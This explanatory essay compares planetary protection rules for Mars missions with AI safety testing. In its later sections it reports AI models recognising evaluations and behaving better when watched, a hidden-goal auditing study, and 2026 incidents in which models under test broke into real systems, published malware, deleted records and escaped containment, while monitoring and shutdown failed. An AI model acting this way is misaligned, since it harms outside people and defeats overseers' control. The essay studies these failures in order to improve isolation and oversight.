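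The tables require so much time because some bacteria in cleanrooms are unusually resistant to heat. A second treatment may kill a smaller share of the spores than the first, because the survivors tend to be the resistant ones. As in the Europa calculation, multiplying the two reductions would then understate the number left. This is probably one reason ESA does not let engineers add up separate treatments.

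The inference is still reasonable, because microbiologists have repeatedly measured how heat affects hardy spores, and engineers can prove with thermometers that the coldest part of a lander got hot enough. An outsider can check this temperature record, which replaces a spore count that would be impossible.

### Keeping a clean spacecraft clean

A test shows how clean a spacecraft is on the day of the test, but later work can contaminate it again. In a simplified example from the ESA handbook, a lander's parts have 62 square metres of surface and arrive with 300 spores per square metre, or 18,600 in all.

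| Stage | Assumed change | Spores afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 40% increase | 26,040 |
| Test in a vacuum chamber | 100% increase | 52,080 |
| Vibration test | 30% increase | 67,704 |
| Heat treatment | Hundredfold reduction | 677 |

The vacuum test is especially dirty because air flows out of the equipment and back in, carrying contaminants from hidden surfaces to outer ones. Projects usually reserve about 20% of their spore allowance for accidents.

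The timing of the heat treatment also matters. If engineers in the example heated the parts on delivery, the number of surviving microbes would more than triple during the later stages, and air and people could add new ones. Viking's engineers avoided this by sealing each lander before heating it. A sterile container protects its contents only while it stays closed, which became an issue when engineers opened a box of Curiosity's drill bits before launch.

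COSPAR recommends that Category III and IV missions use cleanrooms with filters that limit the air to roughly 3.5 million particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic metre. People produce over 70% of the contamination in these rooms, so workers wear hoods, masks, gloves and overalls. NASA expects missions to report mishaps such as a medical emergency, or a bird or bat near the spacecraft.

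The people who build a spacecraft have a schedule to meet, so both NASA and ESA involve someone else in the testing. ESA's planetary protection officer inspects each laboratory and watches the staff take and process samples before granting certification, which usually lasts a year. ESA also runs its own verification campaigns. *NASA's Revised Planetary Protection Policy and Implementation* (Seasly, 2022) lists independent verification among the duties of NASA's officer, who works in the agency's safety office and not for the mission. This protects the officer from the project's deadlines, but not from pressure that affects the whole agency.

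### What the spore test misses

The test detects microbes that survive brief heating and then grow in air, at 32°C, with plenty of nutrients. Mars is cold and has very little oxygen and few nutrients, so the test may miss some of the microbes most likely to grow there. It can miss microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen or that need salt, alkaline conditions or low nutrient levels, and it misses living cells that don't grow in laboratories at all. Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich cite an estimate that the test identifies less than 0.1% of the organisms on a spacecraft.

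A spore count that misses 99.9% of the organisms can still be a good index of cleanliness if the number of spores rises and falls with the number of other organisms. The count probably is a good index, since dust, skin flakes and poor handling bring in microbes of many kinds. It is much weaker evidence about whether a spacecraft carries one of the few species that could survive on Mars.

Genetic sequencing could help, because scientists can read DNA without growing the microbes first. An older method reads part of a single gene to identify the bacteria present. A newer one, metagenomics, reads DNA from the whole sample and can show whether the microbes have genes that would help them withstand radiation, salt or cold.

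Sequencing has problems of its own, mostly because spacecraft are so clean:

- Samples from European cleanrooms very often contained too little DNA to detect, and spacecraft surfaces have 10 to 100 times fewer microbes than those in the rooms.
- Laboratory chemicals contain traces of DNA, which can swamp a tiny sample.
- Copying the DNA until there is enough to read makes it hard to tell how many cells there were.
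- Dead cells leave DNA behind. A chemical treatment can usually screen it out, but fails with salt-loving bacteria, which are of particular interest on Mars.

For now, sequencing is better than culture for identifying microbes but worse for counting them. ESA uses sequencing to learn what lives in its cleanrooms but not to certify a spacecraft. NASA lets missions propose it as an alternative to culture and reviews each proposal case by case. *Metagenomics in Spaceflight* (Cowing, 2026) summarises a 2024 NASA workshop whose participants called for shared reference samples, standard procedures and several tiers of testing. Without these, two laboratories could sequence the same swab and reach different conclusions about whether the craft was fit to launch.

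### What a safety case adds

Even a perfect spore count leaves out where the spacecraft is going. Suppose one lander carries 320,000 spores to a dry plain, and another carries 290,000 to a site with damp ground just outside the expected landing area. If both meet the density limit, the first fails the limit on total spores and the second passes, although the second may be more dangerous.

A safety case, which COSPAR calls an assurance case, is a structured argument that can take the destination into account. The team for the first lander might claim that the lander has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of putting a living organism in a habitable place. It would support the claim with the spore count, maps of the landing site, the parachute's reliability, and experiments on how long bacteria survive in Martian sunlight. NASA accepts such an analysis in place of the spore limits for Mars, after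 a review by people with no stake in the mission. In its "case assured" approach, NASA also wants the objectives independently evaluated throughout the mission.

In a safety case, the team has to state and defend its assumptions, and a reviewer can challenge them. A lander, by contrast, can pass the spore test without anyone having to defend the assumption that spores represent the dangerous species.

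However, a persuasive safety case is easier to produce than a low spore count. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard, not long after contractors had completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved already assumed the aircraft was safe. For a routine lander, a fixed limit is probably better, since technicians can check it easily and it leaves little to argue about. Safety cases are most useful for missions that the people who set the limit did not foresee.

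### When a model recognises a test

AI developers also rely on proxies, such as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method of scoring. To test whether an agent would damage a hospital's records, a developer might give it 500 invented record-keeping tasks and count the harmful mistakes. Space engineers extrapolate only between pieces of hardware with the same history, but a developer often has to extrapolate from invented records to real ones without knowing how much they differ.

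An AI model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Microbiologists don't face this problem, because a spore responds to heat in the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have ranked the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

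Recognising a test sometimes changes how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they reasoned that they were being tested. Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

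Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 out of 100 real tasks, recognises 90% of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Testers will see harm in only 1 out of 1,000 tests. If they knew the 90% figure, they could multiply their result by ten, much as technicians correct for spores that stay on the surface. But nobody knows the figure precisely, and the correction becomes useless as the figure approaches 100%, where testers would see no harm at all.

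Microbiologists estimate how many spores their sampling misses by putting a known number on a surface and counting how many they recover. In a similar test for AI, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, failed. These results are encouraging for the auditing methods, though a flaw that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

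Evidence about the setting, such as the lack of a network connection, avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the model behaves. It resembles Viking's temperature record, and developers should rely on it where they can. It is not always enough, because an agent that is useful to a hospital needs some access to the hospital's systems. Planetary protection assumes a high spore density for untested surfaces, and developers could similarly assume that a model is capable of any dangerous task for which they have no convincing test.

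### Safety cases and outside evaluators for AI

OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has begun to use safety cases for its models. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Reviews at several stages make sense for the same reason engineers test a spacecraft more than once. A model that was safe in a research environment may not be safe after the developer retrains it or gives it access to email.

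A useful AI safety case would specify the model version, the tools it can use, the setting it will enter, and the changes that would invalidate the argument. It would also need to justify any assumption that repeating a safety measure removes the same share of failures each time. Suppose safety training removes 99% of harmful responses. A second round of the same training could remove far fewer than 99% of the rest, because the remaining failures may be the ones this training does not affect, just as the spores that survive heating tend to be the resistant ones.

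Developers have a commercial interest in finding their systems safe, so it matters who else can examine the evidence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

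OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The experiment with the hidden goal suggests that this kind of access is valuable, because the only team to fail was the one limited to talking to the model. In some ways the new evaluators are more independent than NASA's planetary protection officer, since they work for separate organisations. But the company still chooses the evaluators and sets the terms of their access. Their right to publish is weaker than the officer's formal role, because the officer or a senior safety official must agree to a mission's planetary protection documents.

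Published results will be most useful if readers can judge how reliable they are. COSPAR asks missions to report their estimated number of microbes, the method they used, and the statistical uncertainty. An equivalent report for an AI agent would give the number of trials, the settings they covered, and how often the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

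## Limits on where an autonomous craft may go

A lander that is clean enough for most of Mars may still be too dirty for the planet's special regions, where Earth organisms are likely to replicate. COSPAR's definition of these regions also covers any place with a high potential for living Martian organisms, but scientists have not identified any on that basis because they know too little about such organisms.

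### Two limits and their margins

The physical test is the same as for an inoculation event. A place must be warmer than −28°C and have a water activity above 0.5 at the same time. *Microbial activity in Martian analog soils after ionizing radiation* gives −18°C as the lowest temperature at which microbes can multiply, which leaves a safety margin of ten degrees. The margin for water is thinner. *Growth of microorganisms in a Martian regolith simulant at reduced water activity* (Raghavendra, Zorzano and Martin‑Torres, 2026) gives 0.585, for a fungus, as the lowest water activity at which growth has been documented.

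Requiring both conditions at the same time excludes much of Mars. Measurements by the Curiosity and Perseverance rovers suggest that the ground often exceeds a water activity of 0.5, but only on nights when it is colder than −83°C. By the time the ground warms up, it is too dry.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested the water limit. They heated imitation Martian soil, made from Mojave Desert rock, until they could detect no DNA in it. They then sealed it in dishes at 30°C and supplied water only as vapour. At a water activity of 0.34, each half-gram sample had accumulated about two billionths of a gram of DNA after 30 days, but this was gone by day 60. No DNA appeared at a water activity of 0.12.

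The researchers call this "possible replication" and do not propose a new limit. Their caution is sensible because each measurement came from only three dishes. Under the microscope, they saw one to three intact cells per image at 0.34, barely more than the zero to two just after heating the soil.

If the finding holds up, the water limit has no margin at 30°C. That would change little on the open surface of Mars, where lowering the limit to 0.34 would raise the −83°C figure by only two or three degrees for the same amount of vapour in the air. It could matter more in a warm cave.

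### Dark streaks on Martian slopes

The best-known uncertain cases are recurring slope lineae, dark streaks that appear on steep slopes, fade, and return with the seasons. They are typically a few metres wide and hundreds of metres long, and researchers had counted 452 possible examples by September 2016, according to Scientific American's *Fear of Spreading Earth Germs*. The streaks might be salty water seeping downhill after warm weather thaws ice in the soil. They might also be dry debris sliding in a way that looks like a flow, and infrared data from orbit suggested that typical streaks contain no more than 3% water.

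NASA treated the streaks as special regions while scientists were still arguing about them. Such caution can restrict missions long before anyone finds water. *Discovery of recurring slope lineae candidates in Mawrth Vallis, Mars* notes that the new candidates could limit rover routes in an area mission planners have long favoured.

Critics consider this incoherent. *Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?* quotes two defenders of the rules, Rummel and Conley, as writing that "no confirmed Special Regions have yet been shown to exist on Mars", and asks what the rules are then protecting. The rules protect places that might qualify, because a dirty rover sent to check one could contaminate it.

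The critics have a stronger case when they argue that the limits hold back science. *Searching for Life on Mars Before It Is Too Late* objects that even the European ExoMars rover, designed to look for life, will not explore special regions. Unless somebody pays for a cleaner rover, scientists will have to study the most promising places from a distance.

### Landing in a region, or driving and drilling into it

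If a craft lands inside a special region, the whole craft must meet the 30-spore limit. If it lands elsewhere and reaches the region by driving or drilling, the team can either clean the whole craft to that standard or sterilise only the parts that will touch the region and keep them clean until they get there.

The second option probably exists because most of the craft can stay outside the region. Landing inside the region brings in the whole craft, and a crash could scatter unsterilised electronics there. A craft that parks on dry ground and lowers a sterile drill into damp soil leaves most of its microbes at the surface.

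The option is less convincing for a rover that drives in. Its wheels may be sterile, but dust can fall from the body above them. *Habitability on Early Mars and the Search for Biosignatures* says that the whole ExoMars lander and rover would need sterilising, as the Viking landers did, before the mission could enter a special region. The team instead planned to avoid special regions and sterilise only the drill and the other parts that handle samples.

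A sterile drill can pick up microbes from the arm that holds it, dust on the rover's deck, or the people who install it. COSPAR therefore requires a way to prevent recontamination, such as a protective cover called a bioshield. A team could seal the drill inside the cover before sterilising it and open the cover only at the edge of the region.

Schedules and last-minute changes can defeat such plans. Leonard David, a columnist for Space.com, reports that Curiosity's developers decided internally to skip a final cleaning step for the rover's drill bits, which departed from the mission's planetary protection plans.

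COSPAR is stricter on icy worlds. If a craft there drives or drills into a place warmer than −28°C, the entire landed system must meet the 1 in 10,000 limit on the chance of contamination. The calculation must also include the chance that the parts touching that place have been recontaminated.

A spacecraft could create a special region. If a lander with a hot radioactive power source crashed over buried ice, the heat might melt some of the ice and leave a warm, damp pocket. COSPAR wants such possibilities assessed case by case, so a mission team can't rely only on a map of conditions before the landing.

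### How close Curiosity could go

In 2016, the Curiosity rover's route up Mount Sharp was taking it towards slopes with possible streaks, and engineers had only partly sterilised it before launch. NASA's planetary protection officer, Catharine Conley, thought contamination was unlikely from kilometres away. She said in the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *NASA Weighs Use of Rover to Image Potential Mars Water Sites* (2016) that NASA would need to understand how easily Earth organisms come off the rover before letting it go much closer.

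According to Scientific American, Curiosity was then about 5 kilometres from the possible streaks and would come no closer than about 2 kilometres on its planned route. The streaks were also too steep for it to touch, because it cannot climb slopes of 25 degrees or more. NASA was calculating how long the microbes aboard could survive and whether the weather could carry them several kilometres. The rover's project scientist, Ashwin Vasavada, said that nobody had quantified this well for any mission.

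Curiosity had photographed 8 of 58 possible sites and seen no changes. David also reports that dozens of streaks near the base of the mountain had faded and had not returned in later Martian years, so the danger may never have existed. The steep slopes and a convenient route had kept the rover away before anyone could calculate a safe distance.

### What Perseverance decides for itself

Human planners choose Perseverance's destination and send it waypoints along the route. They also draw "keep-in" and "keep-out" zones on a map made from orbit. The rover's software then looks for a path between the waypoints. It searches up to 15 metres ahead and checks the height of the ground under each wheel, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025).

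Perseverance's software could choose its own way around obstacles on about 75% of the distance the rover drove. JPL describes more than 90% of the journey as autonomous, which overstates the rover's freedom because the figure includes every drive on which it mapped the terrain (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025, *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*). On about 15% of the total distance, the rover made a map but followed the path from Earth without using the map to judge safety. The 75% share was the same in December 2025, after more than 42 kilometres (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *Roving on the Edge*).

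Planners also limit wheel slip, driving time, suspension angles and motor current on each drive, according to *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024). Early in Perseverance's mission, planners sent the rover around a rugged area called Séítah because they expected its software to cover the longer but easier route faster.

These limits are meant to protect the rover, but engineers could also draw a keep-out zone around a special region. Their experience with these limits is therefore useful evidence of how well such boundaries work.

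A good feature of the rover is its two separate limits on tilt. The first restricts the slopes that the software may include in a path. The second stops the rover if a sensor, checked eight times a second, shows that it has tilted too far. When the route became steeper, engineers raised the planning limit in stages from 16 to 24 degrees, and thousands of simulations supported the change. They left the stopping limit at 25 degrees, so the rover would still have stopped at that tilt if the new settings had been wrong.

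Caution had shortened the drives. For two months in 2024, the software could find no acceptable path through rough ground, so people had to plan the drives in detail. The average drive fell to about 43 metres, compared with about 130 metres when the software chose the path.

### The drives planned with Claude

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance completed the first drives on another world that an AI had planned. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) gives the distances as 210 and 246 metres. Human planners normally choose the waypoints and usually place them no more than 100 metres apart. For these drives, JPL's engineers had Anthropic's AI model, Claude, choose them.

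The process had several steps, which JPL and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describe:

1. Engineers gathered data and lessons from years of driving the rover and gave them to Claude through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.
2. Claude analysed high-resolution images from orbit, along with data on slopes, to find bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other important features.
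3. It joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL had developed for earlier rovers.
4. Engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover. They checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's predicted positions, and looked for hazards.
5. The rover's drivers reviewed the route, made small changes and sent it to Mars.

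The drivers' most informative change was in a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the view from orbit, so the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely. They changed little else, and NASA's map of the second drive shows that the rover's track closely matched the planned one.

JPL's announcement says the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". This fairly describes the first draft, but not the route the rover followed. JPL also says Claude used the same images and data that planners rely on, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement about the missing ground images.

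The drives show that Claude could draft a usable route over this terrain. They are much weaker evidence that it could plan safely without review, because there were only two drives and people corrected the plans. Neither account compares Claude's routes with routes people drew independently for the same ground. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result, reports that the engineers estimate that using Claude will halve planning time.

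People controlled the data Claude received, the checks, the final edits and the decision to send the commands. Claude was not aboard the rover and could not change the route once the drive began. Perseverance's existing software navigated during the drive, within limits that did not depend on Claude.

The distance to Mars made this oversight easier, because engineers had a complete plan to inspect before anything moved. An AI agent on a computer network often takes each step as soon as it chooses it. Its developer could require it to pause for a similar inspection, at least before irreversible steps.

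### When the map is wrong or the rover is lost

Perseverance has no satellite navigation. It estimates its movement by comparing successive camera images, and small errors accumulate. On long drives its estimated position can be wrong by up to 35 metres, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). A rover with an error that large could drive into a forbidden area while its software still located it outside.

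The software therefore enlarges the keep-out zones and shrinks the keep-in zones as its uncertainty grows. Suppose planners mark a safe corridor 40 metres wide:

usable width = 40 − (2 × position uncertainty)

If a rover's position in a 40-metre-wide corridor is uncertain by 5 metres, it can use only the middle 30 metres. If the uncertainty reaches 20 metres, the rover has no usable width left, so it stops and waits for help from Earth. This rule works well for important boundaries because it restricts the machine more as uncertainty grows.

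Since February 2026, Perseverance has also been able to correct its position by matching a panorama with a map from orbit. The method takes about two minutes and is accurate to about 25 centimetres. In tests on data from 264 earlier stops, it found the right location every time. The processor that runs it has some damaged memory, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts an answer only if two results agree.

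More precise positioning does not correct errors in the map. Planners expected Summerland Trail, a slope on the route out of Jezero Crater, to be easy because it looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The soil was so loose that the wheels slipped and many drives ended early. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that the shape of the ground does not reveal how soft it is or how much wheels will slip.

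A boundary to prevent contamination would be harder to set correctly than one around loose sand. A rover's wheels slip almost at once in sand, but it could push a living spore into damp soil without any of its sensors detecting a problem. The boundary would therefore need a generous margin for errors in both the map and the rover's estimate of its position.

People may also switch off a check that keeps stopping the rover. In late 2024, Perseverance crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that its software could not track its movement, and two drives ended early. For the third drive, planners disabled the usual protection and required a successful position check only once every 20 metres.

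The exception was reasonable because the ground was firm and engineers had designed the rover to free itself even after its wheels had turned for 20 metres without moving it forward. The drive succeeded, but the same exception would be reckless beside a special region because the rover could not retrieve the microbes it left behind.

### Permitted domains for AI agents

Makers of self-driving vehicles define an "operational design domain", the set of conditions in which a system is designed to drive. It might cover motorways in daylight and dry weather. If heavy rain begins, the car is still on a permitted road but has left its domain, so it should hand over to a driver or stop somewhere safe.

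Developers can similarly restrict which tools AI agents use, which networks they reach and which tasks they perform. The agent column in the table is a proposal based on the other two columns.

| | Perseverance | Self-driving vehicle | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted places | Keep-in zones | Certain roads or districts | Listed networks and databases |
| Permitted conditions | Limits on tilt, slip and driving time | Limits on weather, light and speed | Limits on tools, tasks and hours |
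| Warning sign | Growing uncertainty about position | Poor visibility or an unfamiliar road layout | A system that cannot prove its identity |
| Response | Stop and wait for Earth | Hand over or stop safely | Stop making changes and ask a person |

COSPAR also allows a mission to sterilise only the parts of a craft that touch a special region. A hospital could similarly keep a general-purpose agent away from its patient records and give it one small, thoroughly tested program that can do nothing but move appointments. The hospital would then have much less to verify.

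The program would also need protection against something like recontamination. If the agent reads a malicious email and passes the email's instructions to the program, the program may cancel a hundred appointments. It should therefore check each request itself, limit how many it accepts, and be retested after every update.

The hardest case is an agent that obeys all its limits but is working in the wrong place. Suppose the hospital lets an agent practise deleting duplicate patient records in a copy of its database. During a repair, a technician redirects the copy's network address to the real database and forgets to change it back. The agent then deletes real patients' records, even though its tool, the address and the task are all permitted.

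A longer list of permissions would not help, because the list is already wrong. The hospital also should not rely on the agent to notice the error, since Claude models have mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

The hospital needs a check that does not depend on the address or the agent's judgement. It could give the agent a password that works only on the copy. It could also put a digital certificate on the copy and have separate software verify it before every deletion. If the certificate were missing, the agent would lose permission to change anything, much as Perseverance loses its corridor when its position is too uncertain.

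This works where somebody controls both the agent and the systems it enters. On the open internet, most systems have no certificate showing whether an agent may make changes there, and their owners may not know it is coming. An agent with a web browser should therefore start with read-only permission and gain permission to make changes one site at a time.

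## Accidental entry and safe disposal

A spacecraft can reach the surface of Mars even if nobody planned to land it. An orbiter's engine may fail as it arrives, or the thin upper atmosphere may slowly drag it down after its mission ends. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to a navigation error in September 1999. The manufacturer's software reported the thrusters' effect in pounds of force, but the navigators' software treated the figures as newtons. The craft arrived far too low and probably broke up in the atmosphere.

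### Unlikely to arrive, or clean enough to land

Under COSPAR's rules, the team behind a Mars orbiter or flyby can show that the chance of any part of the spacecraft hitting Mars is at most 1% in the first 20 years after launch and at most 5% in the following 30. Otherwise, it must make the spacecraft as clean as an ordinary lander, with no more than 500,000 spores in total.

The team must either show that entry is unlikely or make the craft fit for entry. A plan not to land satisfies neither condition. The calculation of how likely entry is has to cover failures as well as normal flight, so the team cannot assume that the engines will work or that everyone will use the same units. The rule also applies to craft on their way elsewhere, such as Europa Clipper, which used Mars's gravity in March 2025 to bend its path towards Jupiter.

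The choice between the two conditions depends partly on the orbit. A craft in a high orbit may stay up for centuries, and showing this by calculation takes less work than cleaning the craft. A low orbit gives sharper pictures but brings the craft down sooner, so its team may find it easier to clean the hardware.

Together, the two impact limits allow about a 6% chance of a crash within 50 years:

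1 − (0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.06

This is lenient compared with COSPAR's other limits. In 1964, COSPAR wanted an unsterilised flyby or orbiter to have at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of crashing, and today's limit for the first 20 years is more than 300 times higher. With a 6% chance of a crash, the chance of contamination stays below 1 in 10,000 only if fewer than about 1 crash in 600 contaminates the planet. That is plausible, because entry heats much of the hardware and most of the surface is hostile to Earth life. The rule therefore relies on harsh conditions on the planet as well as on good navigation.

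The permitted risk per year also roughly triples after the first 20 years. COSPAR may have allowed this because spacecraft eventually run out of fuel, and then nobody can raise their orbits.

### Aiming to miss

After the last stage of a rocket releases the spacecraft, the stage coasts along almost the same path, and nobody steers it. If the rocket were aimed straight at Mars, the empty stage would head there too.

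Navigators use trajectory biasing to keep the rocket stage from hitting Mars. They aim the rocket to one side of the planet, and after separation the spacecraft corrects its course while the stage flies past. COSPAR requires that the chance of any part of the launch vehicle hitting Mars be no more than 1 in 10,000 over 50 years. Cleaning the stage to a lander's standard is not an alternative to meeting this limit.

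A simplified calculation shows how far off target the rocket has to aim. Assume that small errors at launch scatter the stage's arrival around the aim point in a bell curve. The chance of an impact is then roughly:

P ≈ (r² ÷ 2s²) × e^(−d² ÷ 2s²)

Here *r* is the radius within which the stage would hit Mars, allowing for the pull of the planet's gravity, *s* is the typical error in each direction, and *d* is the distance between the aim point and Mars. Suppose *r* is 7,000 kilometres and *s* is 50,000 kilometres. If the team aims the stage directly at Mars, the chance of an impact is about 1%. Aiming 160,000 kilometres to one side reduces the chance to about 6 in 100,000, which meets the limit for that first pass. The team must also check whether the stage could return to Mars later in its orbit around the Sun.

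Aiming further from Mars means the spacecraft needs more fuel to correct its course, but it makes the most likely failures harmless. If the spacecraft breaks down before the correction, it misses Mars along with the rocket stage. It can reach the planet only if its engines work and somebody commands them to fire.

### How Galileo and Cassini ended

Galileo, which NASA had not sterilised, orbited Jupiter from 1995 to 2003. By the end, the craft was nearly out of fuel and radiation had damaged its electronics. If controllers had let it run out of fuel in orbit, the gravity of Jupiter and its moons could eventually have pulled it into Europa, where Galileo itself had found evidence of an ocean. To avoid that collision, they sent it into Jupiter while they could still control it.

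Cassini, which reached Saturn in 2004, raised the same concern for two moons, Enceladus and Titan. In April 2017, a last close pass of Titan put the craft on a path that would end in Saturn's atmosphere. It would have entered the atmosphere that September even if controllers had lost contact with it. They used the remaining months to fly it repeatedly between the planet and its rings.

Both giant planets were acceptable places to end a mission. They are in Category II, and the heat of entry destroyed the craft.

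Controllers had to choose the final target, keep enough fuel to reach it, and pick a date when the radio, computer and thrusters would still work. The date was probably the hardest decision. NASA extended both missions by years, which produced important science. But each extension left controllers with an older craft and less fuel, and a breakdown before the last manoeuvre would have left it drifting among the moons.

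The team still has duties after disposal. COSPAR recommends a report, within a year of the mission's end, identifying any areas the craft may have contaminated. It also recommends keeping a returning spacecraft away from Earth if its containment may have failed and nobody can sterilise the sample.

### AI models that left their tests

In 2026, AI models under test reached real outside systems they were not supposed to contact. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the company's first three cases on 30 July. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed. A much wider search then found no others as serious.

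All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Each model received a fictional scenario and had to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model could attack. As is usual in these tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic includes in its released products.

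The table summarises the cases as Anthropic describes them in its September assessment.

| Model | How it interpreted its surroundings | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stated repeatedly that they were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed, and got into a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Investigated, and decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
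| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target | Downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet studied in the same depth | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness. A model with biased reasoning interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and a reckless model is willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

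The evidence for the new explanation is better. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed what it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when this evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had tried to hide their actions, coordinate with other agents or pursue goals beyond the task. Anthropic is assessing its own products, though, and has asked METR to investigate independently.

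Other developers have had similar incidents. Meta disclosed that a model had reached real organisations during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The Indian Express article *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* reported in September 2026 that Google's models had done so too.

### Which half of the rule failed

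A model in a closed test is like an orbiter, since nobody plans for it to enter outside systems. Under the either-or rule, a developer would have to show that the model was very unlikely to get out, or make it fit to operate outside. Anthropic's tests met neither condition, because the isolation failed and the models had no safeguards to stop them once they were online.

By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model then took unauthorised actions on the live internet. This test was more like a landing, and better isolation would not have been an answer because access was part of the plan. The model needed to be made safe for entry, for example with a strict list of permitted systems and a monitor that could block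 its actions.

COSPAR's limit of 1 in 100 for orbiters would be far too lenient if applied directly to AI tests. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought the model could have obtained internet access. The three incidents it found involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Each run could have had a risk well below 1 in 100, and real companies would still have been harmed. The risk may also have been much higher than this average in the runs where the connection really was open.

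For a test like Anthropic's, the limit on rocket stages is a better model. Testers remove safeguards on purpose to measure everything the model can do. Like the team behind a rocket stage, they have given up making the model fit for entry, so they need much stronger evidence that it will stay out. As a first step, they could have separate software try to reach the internet before each run, and begin the test only if the attempt fails. The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter is also a good reason to check the connection between two organisations' systems, since each organisation may assume that the other has handled a detail.

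Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it also wants Claude to behave well when other protections fail. For capable agents, then, it would require both isolation and good behavior, whereas COSPAR's "or" requires only one of its two protections. That is sensible for ordinary use, but in a test that deliberately removes safeguards, the agent's good behavior will always be a weaker protection than it should be.

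### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI had already tightened the isolation of its models when several broke out of a test environment, in an incident that affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the escape, its best-documented one, in July 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company paused some training for two weeks, separated risky work from the internet more thoroughly, and extended its automated monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Staff were to pause any activity that set off a highest-priority alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

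On 20 September, an internal research model in a restricted environment found a gap in the network filtering and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it manually. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) points out that the improvements made after the Hugging Face incident were insufficient.

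OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model that had escaped. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that when work resumed, the company had barred internet access during the training of its frontier models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

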